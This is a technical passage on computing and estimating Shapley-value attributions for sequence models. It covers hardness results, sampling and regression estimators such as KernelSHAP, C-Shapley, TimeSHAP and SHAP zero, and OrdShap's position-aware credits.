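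Computing exact Shapley values is provably hard for recurrent ReLU networks. Such a network stores a vector h and, at each symbol σ, replaces it with ReLU(Wh + v_σ), where ReLU turns negative entries into zeros. At the end, it returns 1 if a weighted sum of the entries is at least 0. Marzouk and colleagues show that these networks can encode the closest string problem, which is the NP-hard problem of deciding, given m strings of length n and a number k, whether some string differs from each of them in at most k positions.

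For each given string, the network has a group of n + 1 neurons that counts the positions where the input differs from it. The matrix W is the same at every step, so the network needs some way to keep track of its position. It does this by moving the count one neuron along with every symbol. At step t the count arrives at neuron t, where v_σ adds 1 if the given string has a symbol other than σ at position t. At the last step the network subtracts k, and ReLU leaves a zero if the count was at most k. The output layer subtracts what is left in all m groups from 1/2, so the network returns 1 only if every group ends at zero. (The printed start vector puts a constant 1 in the wrong neuron, which is easy to correct.)

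For the strings 110, 011 and 101 with k = 1, the only solution is 111, so the network accepts one string in eight, and the credits for any other input add up to −1/8. With k = 0 there is no solution, and the credits add up to 0 for every input. An algorithm that computed exact credits quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly for strings of any length.

The connection also holds in the other direction. Suppose we keep each position with probability p, as in the integral formula for the credits, and draw independent replacements for the rest. The symbols of the hybrid string are then independent too, so Dᵢ(p) in that formula is the difference between two average outputs. About n such averages give an exact credit. Marzouk and colleagues attribute the general equivalence to Van den Broeck and colleagues. If one can compute an unfamiliar model's average output exactly for independent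 random symbols, one can also compute its interventional credits exactly, and otherwise one should not expect to.

Models that combine many small tests usually can't be written as one small automaton. A small automaton can run each test, but one that runs them all may need a state for every combination of partial results. A general tensor network can store one small automaton per clause of a formula without combining them into a single large one. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk et al.) uses this to prove that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape, although it takes polynomial time for tensor trains.

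Overlapping patterns can also make exact computation hard. A decision tree's output is a sum over its patterns because they never overlap. If a model instead raises an alarm when any of several patterns matches, adding them up counts some strings twice. For example, 111 matches both 11# and #11. A three-state automaton handles this overlap for strings of any length, but Marzouk and de la Higuera note that computing credits for arbitrary lists of overlapping patterns is intractable even with independent symbols.

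### Credits that reproduce a weighted vote

With a single reference string, the credits add up to f(x) − f(r), which takes two model runs to compute and gives no information about the model's output on other strings. Individual credits can still be hard to compute, because a network can reproduce a weighted vote, and finding each voter's Shapley value in such a vote is hard.

In a weighted voting game, each voter has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A voter is a dummy if joining never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With votes of 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4, the third voter is a dummy, and the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With a quota of 3, any two voters win, so each gets 1/3. Deciding whether a voter is a dummy is coNP-complete. A single losing coalition that wins when the voter joins shows that the voter isn't a dummy, but the number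 of coalitions to search grows exponentially with the number of voters.

Marzouk and colleagues turn the vote into a recurrent ReLU network with two more neurons than there are voters. The network reads one bit per voter, adds that voter's votes to a running total if the bit is 1, and compares the total with the quota at the end. The input is all 1s and the reference is all 0s, so the hybrid string for a coalition has 1s only at its members' positions. Each symbol's credit is therefore the Shapley value of the corresponding voter. Adding a voter never turns a win into a loss, so no marginal contribution is negative, and a credit is zero only if the voter is a dummy, meaning one who never changes the outcome. Even deciding whether a symbol's credit is zero is coNP-hard.

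A sigmoid neuron never returns exactly 0 or 1, but with large enough weights its output is within any chosen ε of the result of the vote. A dummy then gets a credit of at most ε. Any other voter changes the result in at least one coalition, so they get at least that coalition's Shapley weight, apart from a small correction. Choosing ε slightly below the smallest Shapley weight separates the two cases. Computing baseline values is therefore hard even for a single neuron.

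The proof for tree ensembles starts from a formula with m clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause has a tree that votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra position, the switch, contains a 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees requires m votes, so every clause must hold. With an input of all 1s and a reference of all 0s, the coalitions produce every possible assignment. The switch gets positive credit exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

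In this proof the difficulty comes from the final threshold. If an analyst explains how many trees vote for a class, rather than which class wins, the output is a sum over trees and exact credits take polynomial time to compute. The log-odds of a single sigmoid neuron are a weighted sum of its inputs, so their credits are easy to compute, while the credits for its probability are hard. For these models, whether exact credits are feasible can depend on which output is explained.

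None of these proofs is about transformers, but a transformer that receives each token's position can also add up votes and compare the total with a quota. There is therefore little reason to expect computing exact Shapley values to be easier for transformers.

### Why a hidden state makes conditioning hard

Conditional values are harder to compute than interventional ones because they require dividing by P(p), the probability of the pattern p. For a Markov chain, an automaton can divide one kept symbol at a time, but a hidden state makes all the kept symbols depend on one another, so the division can't be split up this way.

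Take the two-state HMM from the running example, but let its emission probabilities vary with the position, so that the symbol kept at position t has probability aₜ in state A and bₜ in state B. Then

P(p) = ½ ∏ aₜ + ½ ∏ bₜ

where both products run over the kept positions. An automaton can compute this sum by tracking the two products side by side. But the reciprocal of a sum does not split into one factor per position.

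The table method fails for the same reason. Each kept symbol multiplies the odds of A against B by aₜ/bₜ. Suppose these ratios are the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every set of kept positions then gives different odds, because no two sets of primes have the same product. With 100 positions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible values of P(p), and no two coalitions can share a table entry.

This rules out only one method. To prove that no other method is fast, Marzouk and colleagues rely on an earlier hardness result for decision trees and naive Bayes models. A naive Bayes model draws one hidden value and then all symbols independently given that value, so it is an HMM whose hidden state never changes. A small weighted automaton can represent a decision tree, so the result also applies to weighted automata with HMM reference distributions. A stored dataset causes the same problem, because the conditional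 value divides by the number of stored strings that match the pattern. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that this case is also #P-hard.

The original HMM from the running example is an easy case. Its emission probabilities are the same at every position, so P(p) depends only on how many 1s and 0s the pattern keeps. Tables that record these two counts, instead of only the number of kept positions, give exact conditional credits in polynomial time for strings of any length.

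### Binarized networks: width matters more than depth

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* also examines which feature of a neural network makes its credits hard to compute. It considers binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Each neuron switches on if the number of inputs that agree with its weights reaches a threshold R.

Computing exact credits is #P-hard even for a network with one hidden layer. Such a network can have one neuron per clause of a formula, each connected to the three variables in its clause and switched on if at least one of them has the right value. The output neuron requires all the clause neurons to be on, so the network accepts exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. With uniform references, the number of satisfying assignments can be calculated from the credits, and counting those assignments is #P-hard.

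If the width is fixed, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for independent symbols, datasets and tensor trains. An algorithm can read the input from left to right and keep a running count for each neuron in the first hidden layer, stopping each count at the neuron's threshold. With W neurons, there are at most (R + 1)ᵂ combinations of counts. The final counts determine which neurons are on, and a lookup table with 2ᵂ entries gives the network's output. Later layers affect only the contents of this table, however many there are. The result is a tensor train, for which exact methods exist.

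The exponent makes this practical only for very narrow networks. With thresholds of 50, three neurons have about 133,000 combinations of counts, but ten have more than 10¹⁷. Lowering the thresholds to 5 reduces the number for ten neurons to about 60 million. If both the width and the thresholds stay below fixed limits, the number of combinations does not grow with the length of the input, which makes the computation fixed-parameter tractable. The layers of language models have thousands of units, so computing exact credits for them this way is impractical.

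### Short strings, small weights and estimates

Hardness describes how the running time grows in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out computing credits for a short string. With 20 positions and one reference, about a million model runs cover all the coalitions, whatever the model is. The proofs use networks designed to encode a puzzle, and they don't show that training produces such networks or that typical inputs are difficult.

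The voting proof also needs vote counts with many digits. If 100 voters have at most 1,000 votes each, the total cannot exceed 100,000, and a computer can count the coalitions of each size and total in seconds, using about a billion additions per credit. But rounding a network's weights does not always help, because the closest string construction uses only small weights.

Both proofs also depend on extremely small differences. Among 100 voters, one who matters in a single coalition can have a credit as small as 2 × 10⁻³¹, and the hard problem is to distinguish this from zero. Accepting just one string of 100 bits changes the sum of a network's credits by less than 10⁻³⁰. Someone who wants to know which words drove a prediction can ignore such amounts, and the proofs don't rule out fast estimates accurate to within, say, 0.01.

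They do rule out the stronger guarantee of always coming within 10% of the true credit. An algorithm with that guarantee would have to return zero whenever the credit is zero and a positive number whenever it is positive, so it would identify the dummies in every weighted vote, which is as hard as before. Marzouk and colleagues leave a fuller study of approximation to future work.

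## Estimating the values for neural sequence models

For most transformers and recurrent networks, an analyst has to estimate the credits by running the network on a sample of coalitions. These runs take up nearly all of the computing time, so the cost of a method is usually stated in model calls, with one call per hybrid string. (If the model's output is random, averaging several outputs for a coalition multiplies the number of calls.)

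### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the symbols can return, so the simplest estimate averages over some of them:

1. Draw a reference string z and put the positions in a random order.
2. Run the model on z.
3. Restore the input's symbols one at a time in this order, and run the model after each step.
4. Credit each position with the change in output when its symbol returns.
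5. Repeat with new orders and references, and average the credits of each position.

Every order ends with the input, which we need to run only once, so each order over n positions takes n other calls to the model. However few orders we use, the credits add up to the output on the input minus the average output on the references drawn.

The standard error of a position's average credit over m sampled orders is the standard deviation of its credits across orders, divided by √m. Halving the standard error takes four times as many model calls. For the input 110 and the reference 000, every order gives one of the two 1s a credit of 1 and the other a credit of 0. Each 1's credit has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.5/√m, or 0.05 after 100 orders.

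A simple improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. For 110, position 2 gets the credit in the order 1-2-3 and position 1 gets it in the order 3-2-1, so one such pair gives the exact credits. Chen and colleagues cite evidence in their survey that this works nearly as well as the best of several more complex ways of choosing orders.

If the network reads from left to right, it can also reuse its stored state. Consecutive hybrid strings differ at only one position, so the network needs to recompute just from that position on, which saves about half the work on average.

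### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with the name SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It approximates the value function with a constant plus one number per kept position:

u(S) = β₀ + Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ

The numbers minimise the squared errors [v(S) − u(S)]², weighted by

W(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. If the regression includes all coalitions, each βᵢ is exactly the Shapley value of position i.

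For 110 and the reference 000, the other six coalitions all have weight 1/3, and the best fit gives the three positions credits of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. This fit predicts a score of 1/2 for the pattern 1##, but the actual score is 0. The credits can therefore be exact even if the additive formula predicts the model's outputs badly.

In practice, we draw coalitions with probability proportional to W(S), run the model on them, and solve an ordinary least-squares problem. With one reference, m coalitions take m + 2 model calls. Each call helps estimate every credit, but the regression has no unique solution with fewer than n − 1 different coalitions.

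Pairing helps here too, if we add the complement N∖S for every coalition S that we draw. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. A little rearranging of the Shapley formula gives

φᵢ = Σ over all S that contain i of [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S) − v(N∖S) ]

The credits depend only on the difference in value between each coalition and its complement, which paired sampling measures directly. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP gives the same credits as a paired regression with an extra term for each pair of positions. Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact, given enough sampled coalitions, when no interaction involves more than two positions.

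Text models usually have larger interactions, and the estimates can be unstable. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) reports that KernelSHAP credits for the same text vary considerably with the random seed, and more so for longer texts. An explanation took 3.47 seconds on average, more than 150 times as long as one run of the BERT model. The paper trains a second model to predict the credits directly, since words such as "excellent" tend to matter in many reviews. Once trained, this model is fast, but more calls don't reduce its errors.

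### Too few coalitions or too few references

With random references, sampling error comes from both the choice of reference and the choice of order. For position 1 of the string 110, with reference bits drawn uniformly, a random order and a fresh reference give a credit of 0 or 1, with an average of 28/96, or about 0.29. The variance is 0.207, of which 0.116 comes from differences between references and 0.090 from differences between orders with the same reference.

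Suppose we can afford 1,000 orders. With a new reference for each order, the standard error is 0.014. If we instead draw ten references and use 100 orders for each, it is 0.108, and even a million orders would barely reduce it. (If the analyst chose the ten strings deliberately, for example as the reports of ten comparable companies, there is no such error, because the average over these ten is the target.)

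KernelSHAP is commonly run with a fixed set of background strings, and every coalition then takes one call per string. For an input of 200 tokens and a budget of about 20,000 calls, the options include these:

| Plan | Orders or coalitions | References |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, new reference each time | 100 orders | 100 |
| KernelSHAP with 100 background strings | 200 coalitions | 100 |
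| KernelSHAP with 10 background strings | 2,000 coalitions | 10 |
| Ten sentences as the units | all 1,024 coalitions | 19 |

The second plan is poor because 200 coalitions barely determine 200 credits. The third has enough coalitions for a rough estimate but may have a large reference error. A better plan for KernelSHAP is to use about 500 calls to estimate the average output on the references, which the efficiency constraint requires, and the rest to evaluate coalitions, each with a new reference.

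If a token's credit has a standard deviation of 0.1 across orders, the first plan gives a standard error of 0.01. This is small enough to identify a token with a credit of 0.05, but not to rank tokens with credits of 0.01 and 0.02. Reducing the error to 0.002 would take 2,500 orders, or half a million calls. At BERT's speed in the study above, the first plan's 20,000 calls take less than eight minutes. With a commercial language model, they use four million input tokens.

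Conditional replacements add a third error, from the model that fills the gaps, and more samples do not reduce it.

### Keeping only nearby symbols

A word's effect often depends mostly on the words around it. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) use this in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* to reduce the number of coalitions. In their example, the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks.", finding the credit of "not" mainly requires knowing its effect with and without "heartwarming" and "entertaining".

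L-Shapley ("L" for local) replaces everything more than k places away from position i and computes the exact Shapley value of i among the positions that remain. Neighbouring windows share half of their coalitions, so this takes about 2²ᵏ model calls per position. For 200 tokens, that is 800 calls with k = 1, 3,200 with k = 2 and more than 200,000 with k = 5.

C-Shapley ("C" for connected) uses only unbroken runs of symbols that contain i, and compares the model's output on each run with and without i. The number of model calls grows in proportion to k² times the number of positions, and is about 7,200 for 200 tokens and k = 5. C-Shapley also avoids odd fragments such as "It not heartwarming".

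C-Shapley weights the contribution of i to a run of u symbols by 2/[u(u + 1)(u + 2)]. This is the total Shapley weight of all coalitions in which the run has a replaced symbol on each side. The paper uses this weight for every run, but a run that reaches one edge of the window should have weight 1/[u(u + 1)], and the run that fills the window should have weight 1/u. With k = 1, the printed weights add up to 8/15, so for a model that adds up word scores, the credits would be about half as large as they should be.

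A small window can also produce inaccurate credits. For the input 111 and the reference 000, L-Shapley with k = 1 gives 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, whereas the exact credits are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The window around the first 1 excludes the third, so the calculation doesn't account for the fact that either can replace the other.

Chen, Song and colleagues prove that the expected error of L-Shapley is at most 4ε if the symbol at i is nearly independent of the symbols outside its window. Specifically, ε must bound the expected absolute value of log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where a is the symbol at i and b is any group of symbols outside the window. This must hold given any subset of the other symbols in the window, with or without the model's output also given. For C-Shapley the bound is 6ε, and the symbol at i must also be nearly independent of all positions that don't touch the run, given the rest of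 the run.

The condition resembles the Markov property but is stricter, because "any subset" includes the empty one. In a Markov chain, distant symbols can still depend on each other when the symbols between them are unknown. The bound also assumes conditional replacements, while the experiments use padding.

Long-range dependence can make the error as large as the output. The earlier model returns 1 if the first and last symbols agree. With a long row of 1s as the input and a row of 0s as the reference, the exact credits are all 0. But L-Shapley with a small window never restores both ends together. Restoring either end alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each end gets a credit of −1.

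In the text experiments, every method was allowed four model calls per word. Chen, Song and colleagues replaced the highest-credited words with padding and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best for a convolutional network on film reviews, and L-Shapley and C-Shapley both beat the other methods for a character-based network on news. For a recurrent network that sorts questions and answers by topic, C-Shapley did much better than the rest, while L-Shapley with k = 1, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling did poorly. This is probably because the network relies on longer phrases, and C-Shapley could use runs of up to four words. Four calls per word allow only about four random orders, so the results favour local methods for very small budgets but don't show that they would still do best with a hundred calls per word.

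### Grouping old events

Event logs can be much longer than a review, but often only the recent events matter. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, adapt KernelSHAP to such logs. Each event is a player, and the values of a replaced event are the averages in the training data. Before estimating the credits, TimeSHAP groups old events:

1. Split the log just before the latest event, and treat the older and the newer part as two players.
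2. Compute the exact credit of the older part from the four possible coalitions.
3. If its absolute value is below a tolerance η, treat the whole older part as a single player from now on.
4. Otherwise, move the split one event further back and try again.

Each split takes only two new calls. The older events stay in the calculation, but they share one credit.

Bento and colleagues tested this on a recurrent network that detects when criminals take over a bank account. With η = 0.025, the median length of 1,000 flagged logs fell from 138.5 players to 14. The share of logs short enough for an exact calculation with about 32,000 coalitions rose from 10% to 58.3%. The standard deviation of the credits over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their average, which is still large enough that many individual credits remained unreliable.

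The latest event received 41% of the score on average, but in one log of 286 events it received almost nothing. The largest credit in that log, 0.48, went to a change of account settings four events earlier. A login and several transfers followed the change, a pattern fraud analysts know well.

The rule can fail if old events have opposite effects. Suppose one old event raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Together they have a credit of 0, so TimeSHAP may group them at the first split and hide both. A useful check is to split the old group into a few blocks and see whether any block has a large credit on its own.

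### One transform for many sequences

All the methods so far start again for every input. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost for Future Queried Sequences*, instead build a compact approximation of the model once and use it for every sequence of the same length. The approximation is a Fourier transform. For strings of bits, it writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of positions T:

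f(x) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of 1s of x in T)

If we replace the bit at any position in T with a random bit, the term averages to zero. Each term is therefore an interaction among the positions in T, which share it equally. For the model that looks for 11 and the input 110, position 1 gets 1/8 from its own term, 1/16 from the term for each of the two pairs that include it, and 1/24 from the term for all three positions. These add up to 28/96, the same value as before. For a different input, only the signs of the terms change.

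DNA sequences require a version for four letters. A long sequence has too many terms to compute, so SHAP zero assumes that only a few are large. It runs the model on sequences chosen so that groups of terms add up in known ways. When a group contains only one large term, the algorithm identifies it, subtracts it from the other groups, and repeats. For s large terms, the number of model calls grows in proportion to sn².

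Tsui and colleagues explained two models of gene editing. The times include each sequence's share of the initial computation:

| Model | Length | Sequences | SHAP zero | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 26 letters | 1,038 | 6.5 seconds each | 109 seconds each |
| inDelphi | 40 letters | 134 | 40 minutes each | 55 minutes each |

For TIGER, SHAP zero became faster in total after 61 sequences. For a handful of sequences, it would be much slower than KernelSHAP.

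SHAP zero's credits had correlations of 0.83 and 0.84 with KernelSHAP's. Part of the disagreement comes from the references, because SHAP zero assumes all letters are equally likely, whereas KernelSHAP used 30 sequences from the training data. SHAP zero's approximation was also rough, explaining only 55% of the variance of TIGER's output on random sequences and 82% of inDelphi's. FastSHAP, which trains a neural network to predict the credits, did far worse, with correlations of −0.39 and 0.08.

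### Bounds instead of estimates

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each credit. It uses a technique for proving that a neural network behaves correctly on a range of inputs. Given the range of each input, the technique works out the possible range of every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output.

The algorithm begins with all coalitions in one group and bounds the marginal contribution of position i in that group. It then splits the group into coalitions that keep some position j and coalitions that replace it, bounds each part, and keeps splitting where the bounds are loose. If a group fixes s positions and keeps r of them, its total Shapley weight is 1/[(s + 1) · C(s, r)], so the algorithm doesn't need to process coalitions one by one.

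For position 1 of the string 110 and the reference 000, the marginal contribution is 0 in some coalitions and 1 in others, so the first bounds on the credit are 0 and 1. The algorithm then splits the coalitions by whether they contain position 2. The contribution is always 1 in those that do and always 0 in the rest. Each group has weight 1/2, so the credit is exactly 1/2, and the algorithm doesn't need to split on position 3.

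On tabular data, Verified SHAP found exact credits for networks with up to 25 features. The 25-feature case took 316 seconds, while a standard program that lists all coalitions ran out of memory. For a network with 60 features, Verified SHAP took 13 seconds to find bounds within 10% of the output on either side. It also found exact credits for 64 patches of an image in 34 seconds, because the output was the same for many coalitions. But it failed to find tight bounds for three other networks with fewer than 60 features.

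The method needs access to the network's weights, and these experiments used small networks for tables and images. It probably can't yet handle large language models, since the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. Using it to check estimators on a small network is more realistic. Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that samples every coalition size equally often, was more accurate than the original.

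### Learning the value function with trees

Several recent estimators fit boosted trees to a sample of coalitions to predict the model's output from the list of kept positions. Boosted trees are an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and their Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. By linearity, the model's Shapley values are the sum of the trees' Shapley values and those of the trees' errors. The estimators use the same sample to estimate the Shapley values of the errors.

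Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on excerpts of film reviews with 14 tokens, using 1,440 calls to DistilBERT, a small language model. They could compute exact credits because 14 tokens have only 16,384 coalitions.

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.025 |
| Trees without correction | 0.00036 | 0.019 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.009 |
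| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.007 |
| Trees with correction (RegressionMSR) | 0.000031 | 0.006 |

The correction reduced the squared error more than tenfold. OddSHAP, their own method, uses trees only to find the important interactions, then fits a regression to the differences between coalitions and their complements. It had the best average rank over eight tasks. However, in tests by Boetius and colleagues, a tree-based estimator with correction had volatile errors on neural networks.

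Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the approach to interactions. They find that the correction reliably helps with the credits of single positions but can add more noise than it removes for interactions of three or more positions.

Longer texts have no exact credits to compare with. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explained DistilBERT and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on inputs of 64 to 512 words or sentences. The largest budget was 8n log₂ n calls, or about 20,000 for 300 words. The trees predicted the outputs on masked texts about 15% to 25% better than a linear model. They needed about a tenth as many calls as *SPEX* (2025), an earlier method that searches for a few large Fourier terms. Trees suit this task because large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones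 among the same words.

Good predictions of this kind don't guarantee good Shapley values. The test masks each word with probability one half, so almost all masked versions of a 300-word text keep between 130 and 170 words. Shapley values depend just as much on texts with three words left as on texts with 150. For the same reason, it isn't a fault of Shapley values that they predict half-masked texts badly, as Butler and colleagues note of SHAP.

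### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 15 units | All coalitions | Too few references |
| Up to a few hundred tokens, at least 10 calls per token | Paired LeverageSHAP, or trees with correction | Small credits are mostly noise |
| Random references and a need for simple error bars | Permutation sampling with reversed orders | Slow to become precise |
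| Only a few calls per token | C-Shapley | Misses distant interactions |
| Long logs in which recent events dominate | TimeSHAP | Old effects cancel within the group |
| Hundreds of DNA sequences of equal length | SHAP zero | Rough approximation, uniform references |
| A small network with known weights | Verified SHAP | Bounds may stay loose |

Estimating each position separately can help when most tokens have little effect, because the analyst can stop early on positions whose contributions barely vary and use the remaining model calls on the others. However, each marginal contribution then takes two calls. In a benchmark by Chen and colleagues on tree models, separate estimation did best with 280 features, while paired KernelSHAP did best with 10 and 79.

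When a model may connect distant parts of a text, larger units are safer than a small window. A contract might define a term on the first page and use it on the last. If the contract is divided into ten sections and each is a unit, the coalitions include cases where both pages are present, only one is, or neither is. C-Shapley would need a window as long as the contract to restore both pages together.

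## Separating a symbol's value from its place in the order

Every coalition so far keeps the input's symbols in their original positions, so each credit combines the effect of a symbol's value with the effect of its position. With the reference 000, the two 1s in 110 get 1/2 each, but the two in 101 get 0. We can't tell from the credits for 110 alone whether the model responds to 1s in general or only to adjacent 1s.

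*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a symbol's value from the effect of its position by reordering the symbols. One of the paper's models predicts from an intensive-care record whether a patient will stay in hospital for at least three days. For one patient it predicted a shorter stay, but it often predicted a longer one when the same tests and medicines came in a different order.

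OrdShap moves symbols to different positions in the sequence. Permutation sampling and asymmetric Shapley values also use orders, but these determine when each symbol is restored to its original position.

### A credit for every symbol at every position

Let σ be an arrangement of the input's n symbols. The value w(S, σ) is the model's output, or average output, after we put the symbols in this arrangement and then replace those outside S. For a fixed σ this is an ordinary game, in which symbol i has a Shapley value φᵢ(σ). OrdShap averages these values over the arrangements that put i at position ℓ:

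γ(i, ℓ) = 1/(n − 1)! × Σ over all σ with i at ℓ of φᵢ(σ)

The result is a matrix with one row per symbol and one column per position. Two numbers summarise each row. The value importance is the row's average, and the position importance is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through it:

βᵢ = Σ_ℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄) γ(i, ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄)²

Here ℓ̄ is the middle position, (n + 1)/2. A positive slope means the symbol adds more to the output when it comes later in the sequence.

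For the input 110, the reference 000 and the model that looks for 11, the matrix over 96 is as follows.

| Symbol | At position 1 | At position 2 | At position 3 | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 32 | 0 |
| Second 1 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 32 | 0 |
| The 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the first 1 is at position 1, the other two symbols can complete the string as 110 or 101. Its credit is 1/2 in 110 and 0 in 101, so the average is 1/4. When it is in the middle, the other 1 is always its neighbour, so its credit is always 1/2.

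The value importances add up to the model's average output over all six arrangements minus its output on the reference. Four of the arrangements contain 11, so the total is 2/3, although the model returns 1 for 110. Value importances therefore don't divide up the model's output for 110.

The slopes are zero even though a 1 is worth twice as much in the middle as at either end, because a straight line can't capture a rise followed by an equal fall. A zero slope therefore doesn't prove that position is irrelevant. The 0's row is empty because replacing the 0 with another 0 changes nothing. Moving the 0 to the middle breaks up the 11, but that effect appears only in the rows of the 1s.

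### Three hats, a bag and two gloves

Hill and colleagues illustrate the method with items drawn from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. A pair of gloves is worth 2 after a bag. A single glove and the bag itself are worth nothing. The sequence is hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove.

The sequence is worth 0, because the hats come before the bag and the gloves don't form a pair. Removing items can't change this, so every coalition is worth 0 and all the ordinary Shapley values are zero. But the hats would have been worth 9 if the bag had come first.

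The matrix follows from the payoffs. The bag comes before a hat at position ℓ with probability (ℓ − 1)/5. When it does, the two split the payoff of 3 equally, so the hat's average credit is 0.3(ℓ − 1). The bag shares in the value of all three hats, so its average credit at position ℓ is 0.9(6 − ℓ).

| Item | Credit at positions 1 to 6 | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
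| Bag | 4.5, 3.6, 2.7, 1.8, 0.9, 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hats gain from coming later and the bag gains from coming earlier. The paper is inconsistent about the hats, first describing them as more valuable in later positions and then giving them a strongly negative coefficient. The payoffs show that the slope should be positive, and in conference slides Hill and colleagues also explain a positive slope as more importance later in the sequence.

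A symbol's matrix entry at its own position is not the same as its ordinary Shapley value, because the other symbols still change positions when the entry is computed. For example, the bag is at position 4, where its matrix entry is 1.8, but its ordinary Shapley value is 0.

### Coalitions whose members have an order

Game theorists had already studied groups whose earnings depend on the order of their members. *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues, 2014) mentions universities that share the cost of a foreign expert's visit, where the cost depends on the route. An ordered coalition is a group with its members in a particular order, so {1,2} gives two ordered coalitions, (1,2) and (2,1).

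The two main extensions of the Shapley value to such games differ in where a newcomer joins the order. The Nowak–Radzik value always puts the newcomer last. The Sanchez–Bergantiños value, from *On values for generalized characteristic functions*, averages over every place in the existing order.

The choice between the Nowak–Radzik and Sanchez–Bergantiños methods can change which player gets more. In an example from Michalak and colleagues, player 1 earns 1 alone and player 2 earns 2 alone. Together they earn 3 in the order (1,2) and 8 in the order (2,1). Both methods divide the average, 5.5, between the players. Nowak–Radzik gives player 1 the larger share, 3.5 against 2, because player 1 comes last in the order that earns 8. Sanchez–Bergantiños gives player 2 the larger share, 3.25 against 2.25.

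OrdShap's value importance is the Sanchez–Bergantiños value of a game that assigns each ordered coalition the average of w(S, σ) over all arrangements of the full string that keep the coalition's members in the given order. For the two 1s of 110, these arrangements are 110, 101 and 011, so the coalition's value is 2/3. Hill and colleagues prove that the Sanchez–Bergantiños values of this game are the row averages of the matrix.

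Inserting a symbol at any position makes sense for a list of documents, where each could have come first or last. The Nowak–Radzik value seems better suited to analyzing a growing event log, since a new event is always added at the end.

A simpler way to get the same row averages is to average each coalition's value over all orders first, then compute ordinary Shapley values of the averaged game. Existing estimators such as KernelSHAP therefore still work.

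### Two estimators

With n symbols there are n! arrangements and 2ⁿ coalitions, so Hill and colleagues offer two ways to sample them. The first estimates the whole matrix:

1. For symbol i, draw L random arrangements.
2. For each arrangement, draw K random coalitions without i, as in permutation sampling.
3. Run the model with and without i, and record the difference under i's position in that arrangement.
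4. Average the differences for each position, then repeat for the next symbol.

This takes about 2nKL model calls. (The printed algorithm divides every total by KL, although only about KL/n of the differences belong to any one position. The entries then come out about n times too small.)

The second estimator skips the matrix and fits both summaries by weighted least squares, with KernelSHAP's weights. It approximates w(S, σ), minus the output with everything replaced, by

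Σ_{i∈S} αᵢ + Σ_{i∈S} (position of i in σ − ℓ̄) βᵢ

All symbols share the same model runs, so the method needs only about KL calls. The αᵢ must sum to the average output over arrangements minus the output with everything replaced. The paper's main text has a plus sign in this constraint, but the proof correctly has a minus.

Hill and colleagues prove that the αᵢ are the value importances if the regression includes all coalitions and arrangements. The βᵢ, however, don't always equal the slopes of the matrix. For a sequence of one hat and one bag, the hat's credit is 0 at position 1 and 1.5 at position 2, so its slope is 1.5. The regression returns 0 because it leaves out the full coalition, the only one that can have a nonzero value. In the six-item example, the two results for each hat are close, at about 0.303 and 0.3.

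For one model of hospital stays, the least-squares method took 27 seconds per patient and the sampling method about 23 minutes, compared with 0.7 seconds for KernelSHAP. The least-squares method may be the only practical one of the two for long inputs, but it can't show a pattern like 24, 48, 24.

### Intensive-care records and film reviews

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The inputs were sequences of up to 150 tokens representing tests, medicines and infusions from the first 12 hours of a stay. Four BERT models predicted death or a stay of at least three days. A fifth model, DistilBERT, classified film reviews, with sentences as the units. Each test used 200 inputs and the least-squares estimator.

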